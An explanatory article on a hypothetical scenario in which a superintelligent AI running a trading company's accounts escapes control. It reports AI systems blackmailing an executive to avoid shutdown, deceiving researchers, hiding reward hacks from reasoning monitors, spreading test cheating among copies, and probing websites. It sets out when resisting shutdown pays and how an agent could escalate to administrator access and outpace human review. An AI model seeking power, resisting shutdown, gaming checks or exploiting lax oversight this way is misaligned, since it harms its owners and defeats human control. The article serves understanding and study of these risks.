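# Loss of control over a superintelligent AI that has a company's money, computers and market access

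## The scenario and what it assumes

Loss of control over a superintelligent AI that holds a company's resources is a hypothetical scenario that AI safety researchers study to see how a machine could gain lasting power over humans. In one version, a trading company lets a general AI system run most of its office work. The system pays suppliers, rents servers and places orders on the stock exchange through accounts the company opened for it. It does this well, and after a year nobody looks closely at its work. But training has left it with aims that differ from the owners', and it can pursue its own aims better with more money and computers. So it spends part of what it earns on machines outside the company, runs copies of itself there, and pays people to do what software can't. By the time the directors notice and close its accounts, it no longer depends on the company. If the banks, cloud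 companies and governments that step in next also fail to stop it, people have lost control for good.

### The terms

An AI model is a large file of numbers produced by training, which a computer runs to turn an input into an output. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, with little or no human help. For example, it might read an email, fill in a payment form, check the result and go on to the next task. A company can run the same file many times at once, and each running instance is a copy. The scenario worries people partly because a company needs months to hire a thousand accountants, but to start a thousand copies it needs only compute, the chips and electricity that run and train AI models.

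Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to a computer system who is acting and what they may do. A bank's computer checks the key and the spending limit on a payment order, but it usually can't tell whether the treasurer or the treasurer's software sent it. An agent with the treasurer's key can therefore make the same payments as the treasurer, up to that limit.

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists as of December 2026, but the scenario may not need one. Sotala (2018) argued in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that an AI needs only the "crucial capabilities" for gaining power, such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare, and could be mediocre at everything else. How good the AI has to be at any of these capabilities depends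 on how good the defenders are, so there is no fixed level at which it becomes dangerous.

"Loss of control" usually means that the people responsible for an AI system, or all people, can no longer correct or stop it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that most writing on the subject never explains what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and say it is always relative to who holds it and at what level. Suppose the trading company's agent ignores its instructions and the directors can't switch it off. The company has lost control of the agent, but the company's bank can still freeze the account, the cloud provider can still shut down the machines, and the police can still go to the building. Everyone has lost control only when none of them can do anything that works. In a takeover,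 the AI system has also gained so much power that people cannot take that power back.

The smaller loss is much easier to bring about. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, people can lose control without an AI gaining any power. For example, if an agent wrecks a firm's accounts by mistake, the directors can no longer run the firm, even though nobody has taken it over. Chin and colleagues write that AI far below superintelligence can cause losses of this kind, and that they have been possible for a long time. An incident at one company is therefore good evidence about the early part of the scenario but weak evidence about its end.

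### Where the idea comes from

The oldest part of the scenario comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, a statistician on Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and leaves human intelligence far behind. He mostly welcomed this. According to organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good, he thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Economists and AI researchers have since turned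 the loop into models of accelerating progress, but they disagree about how fast it would run.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) adds money and a company, which are absent from Good's argument, and divides a takeover into four phases. In the first, researchers build an AI that still needs their help to improve. In the second, the AI becomes better at AI design than they are and improves itself, also gaining skills such as strategy, persuasion and hacking. In the third, it prepares covertly, hiding what it wants and gathering resources. In the fourth, it is strong enough to act openly. Bostrom calls this strength a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other things large enough to dominate the world completely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, still expects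 the same order of events. In MIRI's *What’s an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, the AI gives its developers no cause for concern until it is confident of winning, and meanwhile improves its software and acquires hardware.

Access to a company's bank account is part of the third phase. Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with an example, a story in which a secret AI earns a fortune in business under the orders of a group called the Omega Team.

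The best-known recent version is the story of Sable, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable and runs it on 200,000 GPUs for sixteen hours to work on hard mathematics problems. During the run Sable forms its own plans, and Galvanic's safeguards fail to catch them. Copies that Galvanic later releases to the public find one another, steal the model's file, and pay for cloud computers with stolen cryptocurrency. They gather money, compute and human helpers while sabotaging rival AI projects. Then Sable releases a virus that gives people cancer. Desperate for cures, governments and firms give it enormous amounts of compute and let AI run more and more of the economy. Eventually Sable has enough chips to make itself superintelligent and enough machines to keep the power on without people.

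*Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by AI in Context (the video team of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice), quotes the book's figure for how much Sable thinks in those sixteen hours. Sable thinks in vectors, long lists of numbers used in place of words, and each chip produces a hundred per second. In sixteen hours, or 57,600 seconds, 200,000 chips produce about 1.15 trillion vectors. If one vector is worth one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would think 70 million words a year and need about 14,000 years to reach a trillion.

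The scenario depends heavily on "parallel scaling", a training method that the book assumes would make Sable smarter the more of those chips it runs on, like 200,000 brains that share memories. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander objected that nothing like this seems to exist. He added that it conveniently justifies the idea that one AI could go from safe to dangerous overnight, which other people worried about AI doubt. Alexander also found the hacking and the bioweapon unnecessary. People used to insist that nobody would be foolish enough to give an AI access to the internet or a factory, and he thinks events have made that objection laughable. In his view, people would hand AI the economy because doing so makes money.

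The second criticism strengthens the company scenario, since an AI that starts with a company's accounts doesn't need to steal cryptocurrency. AI in Context's retelling avoids the first criticism by leaving out parallel scaling. Their Sable runs as many separate copies and reasons in words, like scaled-up current models, and they argue that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough.

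### Six assumptions

Without the plot, the company scenario rests on six claims, and all of them have to hold.

1. The system seeks control. It has aims its owners did not intend, and it treats power as an instrumental goal, something it wants because power helps with whatever else it wants.
2. It holds access. Somebody has given it, or it has found, working credentials for the company's accounts, computers and trading desk.
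3. It can act in the company's name, so that banks, suppliers and customers treat its orders as the company's own. A key that opens the server room is worth much less if every contract needs a director's signature.
4. It multiplies its resources. An ordinary firm's budget buys an ordinary firm's influence, so the system has to earn far more than it started with.
5. It turns those resources into compute and people. Money in an account does nothing by itself, and somebody has to be willing to sell the chips and do the physical work.
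6. It outpaces or survives the response. Owners, banks, rivals, governments and other AI systems will all try to stop it once they notice.

The probability of the whole chain is the probability of the first claim, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. If the six claims are independent and each has probability p, the probability of the chain is p⁶.

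| Chance of each step | Chance of all six |
|---|---|
| 95% | 74% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 50% | 1.6% |

Someone who thinks each step is 80% likely should still think the whole scenario probably won't happen. For it to be more likely than not, each step needs a chance of about 89%. This supports the sceptics, and it is why they tend to attack the scenario as a pile of assumptions.

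### Why the multiplication misleads

The table holds only if the steps are independent, and they aren't, because most of them depend on how capable the system is. Suppose the system is equally likely to be brilliant, giving each step a 90% chance, or mediocre, giving each step a 10% chance. A careful forecaster asked about any one step would answer 50%, and multiplying six of those answers gives 1.6%. But a brilliant system gets through all six steps 53% of the time, and there is an even chance that the system is brilliant, so the true probability is about 27%, seventeen times higher.

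The scenario can also require fewer steps. A company that develops AI already owns many chips, so a system that controlled them could skip the fourth and fifth steps. With four steps left at 80% each, the combined probability is 41%.

Sotala's main argument in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) is that people could lose control of AI in several other ways, any one of which would be bad. He thinks that a single detailed story invites people to dismiss the danger by disputing its details. The paper lists four ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage over people. One is gradual, as firms hand over more and more decisions because doing so is profitable. Sotala stressed that an AI that had grown powerful this way could still make itself far more powerful through one of the other three.

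The fuller list in Sotala's 2018 post also covers how an AI could become free to act. It might escape, or its makers might release it deliberately, for profit, out of conviction, from criminal motives, in desperation, or because they trust it. Sotala mentions that they might even put it in charge of a major corporation. An AI could also run things while still officially confined. In his example, an AI only advises a corporation, but it effectively controls the company because its advice has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. This AI has no credentials, so the scenario doesn't meet the second of the six assumptions.

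How much extra routes add to the overall chance depends on which steps they share. Suppose there are three routes, and each has to pass the first and last of the six steps (the system wants control, and it beats the response) plus four steps of its own. If each step has an 80% chance, a single route has a 26% chance of succeeding. With three routes, the chance that at least one gets through its own four steps is 79%, and the two shared steps reduce this to 51%. Even a hundred routes would not raise it above 64%, the chance of passing both shared steps. Whether a system would seek control and whether anyone could stop it therefore matter more than any particular way of making money.

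The chance of a takeover also rises with the number of companies. If each of a hundred firms independently ran a 1.6% risk, the chance of at least one takeover would be 79%. The risks would not be independent, however, because many firms would run the same few models, and an early failure at one firm would put the others on guard.

These corrections all raise the estimate, but others lower it. A system that quickly multiplies its money attracts attention from banks, tax offices and competitors, so success at the fourth step makes the sixth harder. The list of steps may also be too short. In the book, Sable puts off making itself fully superintelligent because it isn't sure it could control its successor, and a system that runs thousands of copies of itself would have a similar problem keeping them all on one aim. Adding that as a seventh step with an 80% chance of success lowers the estimate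 from 26% to 21%. Counting up routes can also inflate the estimate, because slight overestimates for each of twenty routes add up to a large overestimate of the total.

An AI that fails to take control can still cause a catastrophe. In one of Sotala's scenarios, several AI systems act early, despite poor odds of success, because a rival might otherwise act first. People contain them all, but only after catastrophic damage. Sotala calls the ability to cause this much damage a "major strategic advantage" and defines a catastrophe as at least ten million deaths.

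### Carlsmith's estimate

The most careful attempt to put numbers on such an argument is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written while he was at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It splits the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true. The premises are about AI in general, not specifically about an AI with a company's resources.

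| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
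| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

His answer was about 5%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He asked readers to treat all the numbers as tentative. Low and high guesses for each premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also called the product a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false.

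The first two premises look much more likely to be true at the end of 2026 than they did in 2021. Treating both as certain and keeping the other four probabilities gives about 10%. None of these figures is an estimate for the company scenario. That scenario is one of several ways the fourth and fifth premises could come true, so it must be less likely than all those ways combined.

Soares, the co-author of the Sable story, thinks the danger is far greater, and he criticized the method in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He used a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. Its three premises are that people can build such systems, that safe ones are much harder to make than dangerous ones that look attractive, and that the dangerous ones bring about the catastrophe. Carlsmith gave these premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply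 to about 5% again. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought even this was a bit low, because he suspected he was making the same mistake he saw in Carlsmith's numbers.

Yudkowsky called this mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example came from the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, and so a 2% chance overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump won the nomination.

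Yudkowsky identified three errors in such estimates. People forget to make the later probabilities conditional on the earlier stages, or they adjust them too little. Someone who has watched a candidate win four times learns much more than someone who only imagines it. People also overlook other ways to reach a stage. Finally, they avoid extreme probabilities, so listing more stages can push the estimate for any event towards zero. Giving each stage a 50% chance yields 12.5% with three stages and 1.6% with six, even if the event is the same.

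Carlsmith had anticipated most of this. His probabilities were conditional, and he wrote the shorter version to check whether the number of premises affected the result. The shorter version also gave about 5%, which is weak evidence in his favour, because by then he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. But it does show that most of the gap between 5% and 77% has little to do with the number of stages. The two men disagree about how hard it is to build a safe system and about what happens if people fail to build one.

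Others doubt that this reasoning is a fallacy. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) an egregious example. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional too, and that he would like to see whether the method works in practice before anyone calls it a fallacy. In the discussion that followed, a former participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters broke questions down like this all the time.

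Soares also argued that survival may need many things to go right. At the trading company, the directors would have to notice the problem, the bank would have to freeze the money, the cloud providers would have to find the copies, and three other safeguards would have to work. If each has an 80% chance of working, the chance that all six work is 26%, so the same arithmetic that made takeover look unlikely now makes safety look unlikely. Which calculation applies depends on whether people need every safeguard to work or only one. If freezing the account is enough to stop the system, a takeover needs many things to go right, and the sceptics have the stronger argument. But if the system survives as long as one copy keeps running somewhere, it is safety that needs many things to go right.

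Carlsmith replied to Soares along these lines. He wrote that some arguments really are conjunctive, meaning that several separate things must all be true, and gave the example of predicting that next New Year's Day a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery. The skill is in dividing an argument into the right premises, and when one underlying fact drives several premises, that fact should become a premise itself. In the company scenario, the obvious candidate is how far the system's abilities exceed those of the people and other AI systems around it. If the gap is small, the system could fail at any of the six steps. If it is very large, the last five are close to a single step, and most of the remaining doubt is about the first, whether the system would seek control at all.

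## Why a system running a business might seek control

The first of the six assumptions is that the system seeks control. It sounds the oddest of the six, because no company would ask its software to seek power. The usual argument for it starts from an ordinary business goal.

Suppose the trading company's agent has one goal, to make as much profit as possible. More money lets it place larger trades, more compute lets it study more of the market, and it earns nothing once the owners switch it off. If its goal were to cure a disease or fill a warehouse with paperclips, money, compute and staying switched on would help just as much. This is called instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals converge on the same instrumental goals.

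In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced systems of almost any design would protect themselves, gather resources, improve themselves and try to keep their goals from changing. All four help an agent achieve its current goals. An agent that pursues profit, for example, can expect less of it if somebody retrains it to pursue something else. By a "drive" Omohundro meant a tendency, with or without any feeling, that will be present unless something specifically counteracts it.

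Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) pairs its claim about instrumental goals with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that is right, a very intelligent system won't necessarily notice that its goal is foolish and drop it. The claim about instrumental goals covers a wide range of goals and situations, but a particular goal in a particular situation may still give no reason to seek power.

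Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, gave the extreme example of a machine that is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and might turn the whole planet into computers to help it. In November 2026 people proved the hypothesis with the help of AI, and no system seized the planet. A hard goal and a lot of intelligence are evidently not enough to cause a takeover unless, as with Minsky's machine, the system is able to take over and nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

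### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues express part of the argument mathematically. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which is a set of possible situations, called states, with rules for how each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a score. A policy specifies the action to take in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

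Suppose an agent can end up in any of ten states. One is shutdown, which it can never leave. The other nine are ways of continuing to operate, and it can stay in any of them forever. If the agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, it heads for the state with the highest reward. If the rewards are assigned at random, each state is equally likely to have the highest, so shutdown is the best choice one time in ten. With 999 other states instead of nine, shutdown is the best choice one time in a thousand.

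The proof works by swapping scores. If a reward function makes shutdown the best ending, swapping shutdown's score with another ending's gives a reward function under which the agent does better by staying on. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has at least one partner that favours something else, so the ones that favour shutdown can't be in the majority among all the ways of shuffling a given set of scores.

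Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state as, roughly, the best reward an agent can get from there onwards, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a single state can expect 1/2. An agent that can pick the better of two states and stay there can expect 2/3, and one with n states to choose from can expect n/(n + 1), or 0.9 for nine states. Having more options therefore raises the reward an agent can expect even before its goal is specified, which is why money is so useful.

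One of the paper's examples is the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. Being caught leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings open. Most reward functions over the game's states make it best to stay alive, even though most of those functions look nothing like the real scoring system.

The theorems don't show how likely any of these reward functions is in practice. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good ones, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking. The results also apply only to optimal policies in finite worlds, and trained systems are rarely optimal. In a 2022 follow-up, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the reasoning to many non-optimal ways of making decisions.

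The shutdown result also assumes a patient agent, one that cares about the distant future nearly as much as the present. In the paper's small example, an agent that cares only about its next step is as likely to prefer the direction with fewer options as the one with more. Turner and colleagues expect very patient agents to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, which is the claim that matters most for a takeover, but it is only a conjecture. They write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes it away from others.

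The theorems therefore give the trading company's directors a reason not to pick a goal carelessly, but they don't show which goal the company's agent actually has.

### When resisting shutdown pays

An agent that would rather stay on still has to compare the expected value of resisting shutdown with that of doing nothing. Suppose the profit-maximising agent earns 100 if it keeps running and nothing if the owners switch it off, and there is a 20% chance that they will. If it does nothing, its expected value is 0.8 × 100 = 80. If it resists, it has a 90% chance of staying on and a 10% chance that the owners catch it and switch it off at once. Its expected value is then 0.9 × 100 = 90, so it resists.

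Small changes to the example reverse the choice.

| What changes | Value of accepting | Value of resisting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 90 |
| Resistance works only 70% of the time | 80 | 70 |
| A failed attempt costs a further 150 | 80 | 75 |
| The agent's goal is a task that it will finish before the owners decide | 100 | 90 |
| The agent values obedience itself at 15 | 95 | 90 |
| The owners would switch it off only if its plan were harmful, and it cares about that harm | 80 | 36 |

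If the chance of shutdown is p and the chance that resistance works is q, an agent gains by resisting when q is greater than 1 − p. An agent with only a 1% chance of being shut down needs a better than 99% chance of success for resistance to be worthwhile. But if the owners have already decided to replace it, p is 100%, and any chance of success is better than doing nothing. A system therefore has the most reason to resist when its owners distrust it and try to switch it off.

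The penalty for a failed attempt has to be large to deter the agent. In the example, it must exceed 100, the whole value of staying on. A penalty also can't hurt an agent that has been switched off, so it has to reduce something the agent cares about that outlasts it, such as the company's future profits. But an agent that cares about those profits no matter who earns them has less reason to resist in the first place, and it gains nothing by staying if its replacement would earn just as much.

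A limited goal gives an agent less reason to seek control, because the agent soon has nothing left to protect. But Bostrom pointed out that an agent told to make exactly a million paperclips could keep gathering resources afterwards to become more certain that it had counted correctly. A goal therefore needs to limit how much effort the agent spends and how certain it tries to be, as well as how much it produces.

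The last row of the table uses an idea from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues. Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that its plan is worth 100 to the owners and a 20% chance that it will do them 200 worth of harm. If the owners switch it off only in the harmful case, accepting shutdown is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80. Resisting shutdown removes that protection and is worth 0.9 × (80 − 40) = 36. The off switch is now useful to the agent because the owners know something that it doesn't. This works only if the agent wants what the owners want and isn't sure what that is.

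So far the agent only wants to stay on. It also has a reason to seek control of the company if successful resistance gives it the company's other accounts, making success worth 200. Resisting is then worth 180, and the bonus of 15 for obedience would have to be more than 100 to change the agent's choice. An agent with a fixed rule against resisting would not make this calculation, so a rule may be safer than a bonus.

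### The agentic misalignment experiment

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published an experiment that gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. Each model had a harmless business goal and could send messages without anyone's approval. In the best-known version, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

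The researchers also tested the two pressures on the models separately. In some runs, a model faced replacement by a newer one with the same goal. In others, it faced no replacement, but the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal. Either pressure alone could lead models to harm the company, for example by leaking its secrets to a competitor. Without either pressure, they almost never did. Direct instructions not to do such things made this behavior less common but did not eliminate it.

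Anthropic called the behaviour "agentic misalignment" and compared it to a trusted employee who starts working against the firm. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, a 2026 study, used passages about the experiment as reading material. In the study's version, Anthropic's researchers write that models from every major provider they tested showed at least some willingness to cause harm, in extreme cases through actions that could lead to a death. They also write that they knew of no such case in real use.

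The setting was artificial. The researchers deliberately closed off gentler options and put the threat, the deadline and the secret close together in a few emails, so a model could hardly miss the chance to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed to be a test. This makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring, because a model may behave worse when it thinks the situation is real.

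Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onwards never used blackmail in this test. That is real progress on the behaviour the test measures, although the scenario was famous by then, and newer models sometimes write that they seem to be in a test. The experiment is good evidence that a model under pressure could choose a harmful way to pursue an ordinary goal, but much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in a real company, where nobody has arranged the emails and a model usually has other options.

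### What newer models have done

The evidence from 2026 concerns stronger models and is mixed. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had taken actions beyond the tasks they gave it.

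The same model was supposed to be much better at working without human help, which a company would want from an agent that runs its office. Its overreach is evidence that a more capable agent can be worse at staying within limits. OpenAI found the problem before release, which counts in favour of the safeguards.

Google had better results with its Gemini 4 Argon model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The paper also describes an accident that makes such results harder to interpret. In one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was mistakenly linked to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning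 them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A supervisor who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

Most of these tests involve one agent at a time, but a company would run many copies. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when agents can see one another's work. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Across 17 experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. An honest agent could fail the test or report it.

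When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could read a record of their teammates' work, 94% of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected was only partly effective. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, even though they had no earlier cheating to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it. The agents seem to have read a description of how the check worked as permission to get around the rule.

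Something similar could happen in a company without any agent wanting power. Suppose one copy fakes a match between an invoice and a delivery, and the accounting software accepts it. Other copies that read the ledger could pick up the trick, and testing a single copy beforehand would have given little sign of this. Vaid also found that warnings from honest agents limited the spread. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. The choice of model mattered as well. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

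The main limits are that Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and that every task was a programming problem with one bad test. The results may be different for tasks involving invoices or trades.

### Whether overreach amounts to seeking power

A system that plans a takeover has to want something for months or years, across thousands of separate tasks. Sceptics doubt that trained models want anything so persistently. Turner himself argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that rewards in training strengthen the behaviour that came before them, and that a system trained with rewards need not want reward. It might instead have a set of habits that different situations trigger. If so, a theorem about perfect maximisers doesn't describe any system built so far.

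Vaid's results fit this picture fairly well. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the largest experiment, with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

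Another objection is that an AI can break a limit without seeking power. An employee who borrows a colleague's password to meet a deadline breaks a rule without trying to take over the firm. Much of the 2026 evidence is of this kind. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes an October incident in which agents in an outside safety evaluation probed the group's website and impersonated its staff. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute made a related complaint, comparing research on AI scheming to the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes.

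The philosopher David Thorstad criticises the leading power-seeking theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). The main difficulty is that although some extra money would help with nearly any goal, an agent wouldn't necessarily pursue money to the point of disempowering humanity, just as most people would find a million dollars useful but very few rob banks.

Those who take the scenario seriously have a good answer to the first objection, at least for a business. Long-range goals are likely to appear there because somebody will ask for them. A firm that tells an agent to raise profits over the coming year, gives it a memory and leaves it to work alone has given it such a goal. The firm also has a commercial reason to buy whichever model pursues that goal most persistently. A model's behavior in a single conversation is weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it keeps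 files and returns to the same plan every day.

The second objection is weaker than it looks, because the argument from instrumental goals doesn't assume a separate drive for power. In Russell's example, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. The best evidence comes from a group of OpenAI agents. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) discusses their activities before the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote an investigation of the agents' behaviour, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that they had worked hard to get better internet infrastructure. Often they had no specific account of how it would help them cheat, only the thought that it might be useful to the group. This is close to what Omohundro predicted, but still some way from a plan to run a company, since the agents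 were trying to pass a test and the episode lasted days.

Thorstad's point about degree is the hardest to answer, and the reply depends on why people don't rob banks. Some think it's wrong, and others expect to get caught. Expecting to get caught corresponds to the bad odds and heavy penalties in the switch-off example, which deter a system less as it becomes more capable, because it fails less often. A superintelligence would have to be restrained by the equivalent of thinking it's wrong, such as a limited goal, a wish to do what the owners want or a settled refusal to resist them. Developers can try to train a system to have these traits. But Claude Opus 4's behaviour depended on whether it thought it was in a test, so good conduct in tests is limited evidence that the training has worked. Carlsmith's 40% for the premise that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones is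 largely a guess about how well such training can work.

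## How an AI system comes to hold a company's computers and accounts

A system that seeks control of a company also needs working credentials, which is the second of the six assumptions. The company might hand them over because the system is useful, or the system might take them by breaking into machines it wasn't meant to use. Companies give software some access every day, and in July 2026 AI agents broke into another company's computers without any person telling them to.

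### How access works in a company

Each computer system in a company keeps a list of accounts and the permissions each one has, such as permission to read the customer file, change a supplier's address or switch off a server. A user account belongs to a person. When the trading company's bookkeeper logs in with her password and a code from her phone, the accounting software looks up her permissions and lets her enter invoices but not erase last year's ledger.

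A service account belongs to a program. At the trading company, for example, a program copies the day's trades from the exchange into the ledger every night. It has to log in, but nobody is awake to type in a code, so it keeps a key in a file, and the ledger accepts any program that presents that key. An AI agent usually works through its own service account or the account of the person it assists. If it uses the bookkeeper's account, the log shows her name on every entry the agent makes, including those she never saw.

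Security staff try to follow a rule of "least privilege", which means giving each account only the permissions its job requires. Working out what each job requires is tedious. People complain right away when an account has too few permissions, but nobody complains about extra ones until somebody misuses them, so permissions tend to accumulate. Sharing one account among several programs also saves work, but then staff can't tell which program did what. OpenAI gave many of its research agents one shared credential for an internal service that supplied software packages, and removed it from new research work in July 2026 after agents had misused it.

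An administrator account can change what other accounts may do. Suppose the trading company has 200 computer systems and its agent has accounts on five of them. If the agent stays within its permissions, it can reach only those five. But most companies run an identity system, a program that the other systems use to check who is logging in. If the agent becomes an administrator of the identity system, it can give itself an account on all 200 systems and close the directors' accounts.

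Several other programs have a similar reach. A secrets manager stores the keys that programs use to log in to one another. A cluster manager starts and stops software on hundreds of machines that work as a group. An update tool can install a new program on every company laptop. A company that puts an agent in charge of one of these programs can therefore give it more power than the finance director has, even though the job looks narrow and technical. These jobs suit agents well because the work happens entirely on computers and people find it dull.

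Even if an agent has permission to make payments, a large one may need a second person's approval, and a well-configured administrator account leaves a record that the administrator can't erase. Both protections depend on other accounts, so somebody has to make sure the agent doesn't hold those as well.

### Being given access

A company usually gives an AI system control of its computers gradually. It first lets an agent read the server logs and answer questions about them. When the answers are good, the company lets the agent propose changes, and an engineer approves each one. Later the agent makes routine changes itself and asks only about unusual ones. Eventually it does an administrator's job, supervising other agents and creating accounts for them.

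Much of this follows from how long it takes to check an agent's changes and how rarely a check finds a problem. Suppose the trading company's agent proposes 240 changes a day, and an engineer needs ten minutes to check each. Checking them all would take five engineers working full time. If one change in 400 is bad, each engineer finds a bad one about every eight working days. The engineers start to approve changes without reading them properly, and their manager notices that the company is paying five salaries for very little. Checking only one change in twenty would take two hours a day, but it would miss 95% of the bad changes.

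The manager can point to the agent's record. If the agent has made 1,000 changes with no bad ones, the true rate of bad changes is probably below 0.3%. This estimate assumes the agent will keep behaving as it did while people were checking. That is a fair assumption for an ordinary program, but it is the point in dispute for a system that might have aims of its own.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found a similar drift among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from approving every action to intervening when something looked wrong, which works well as long as users can see the problem.

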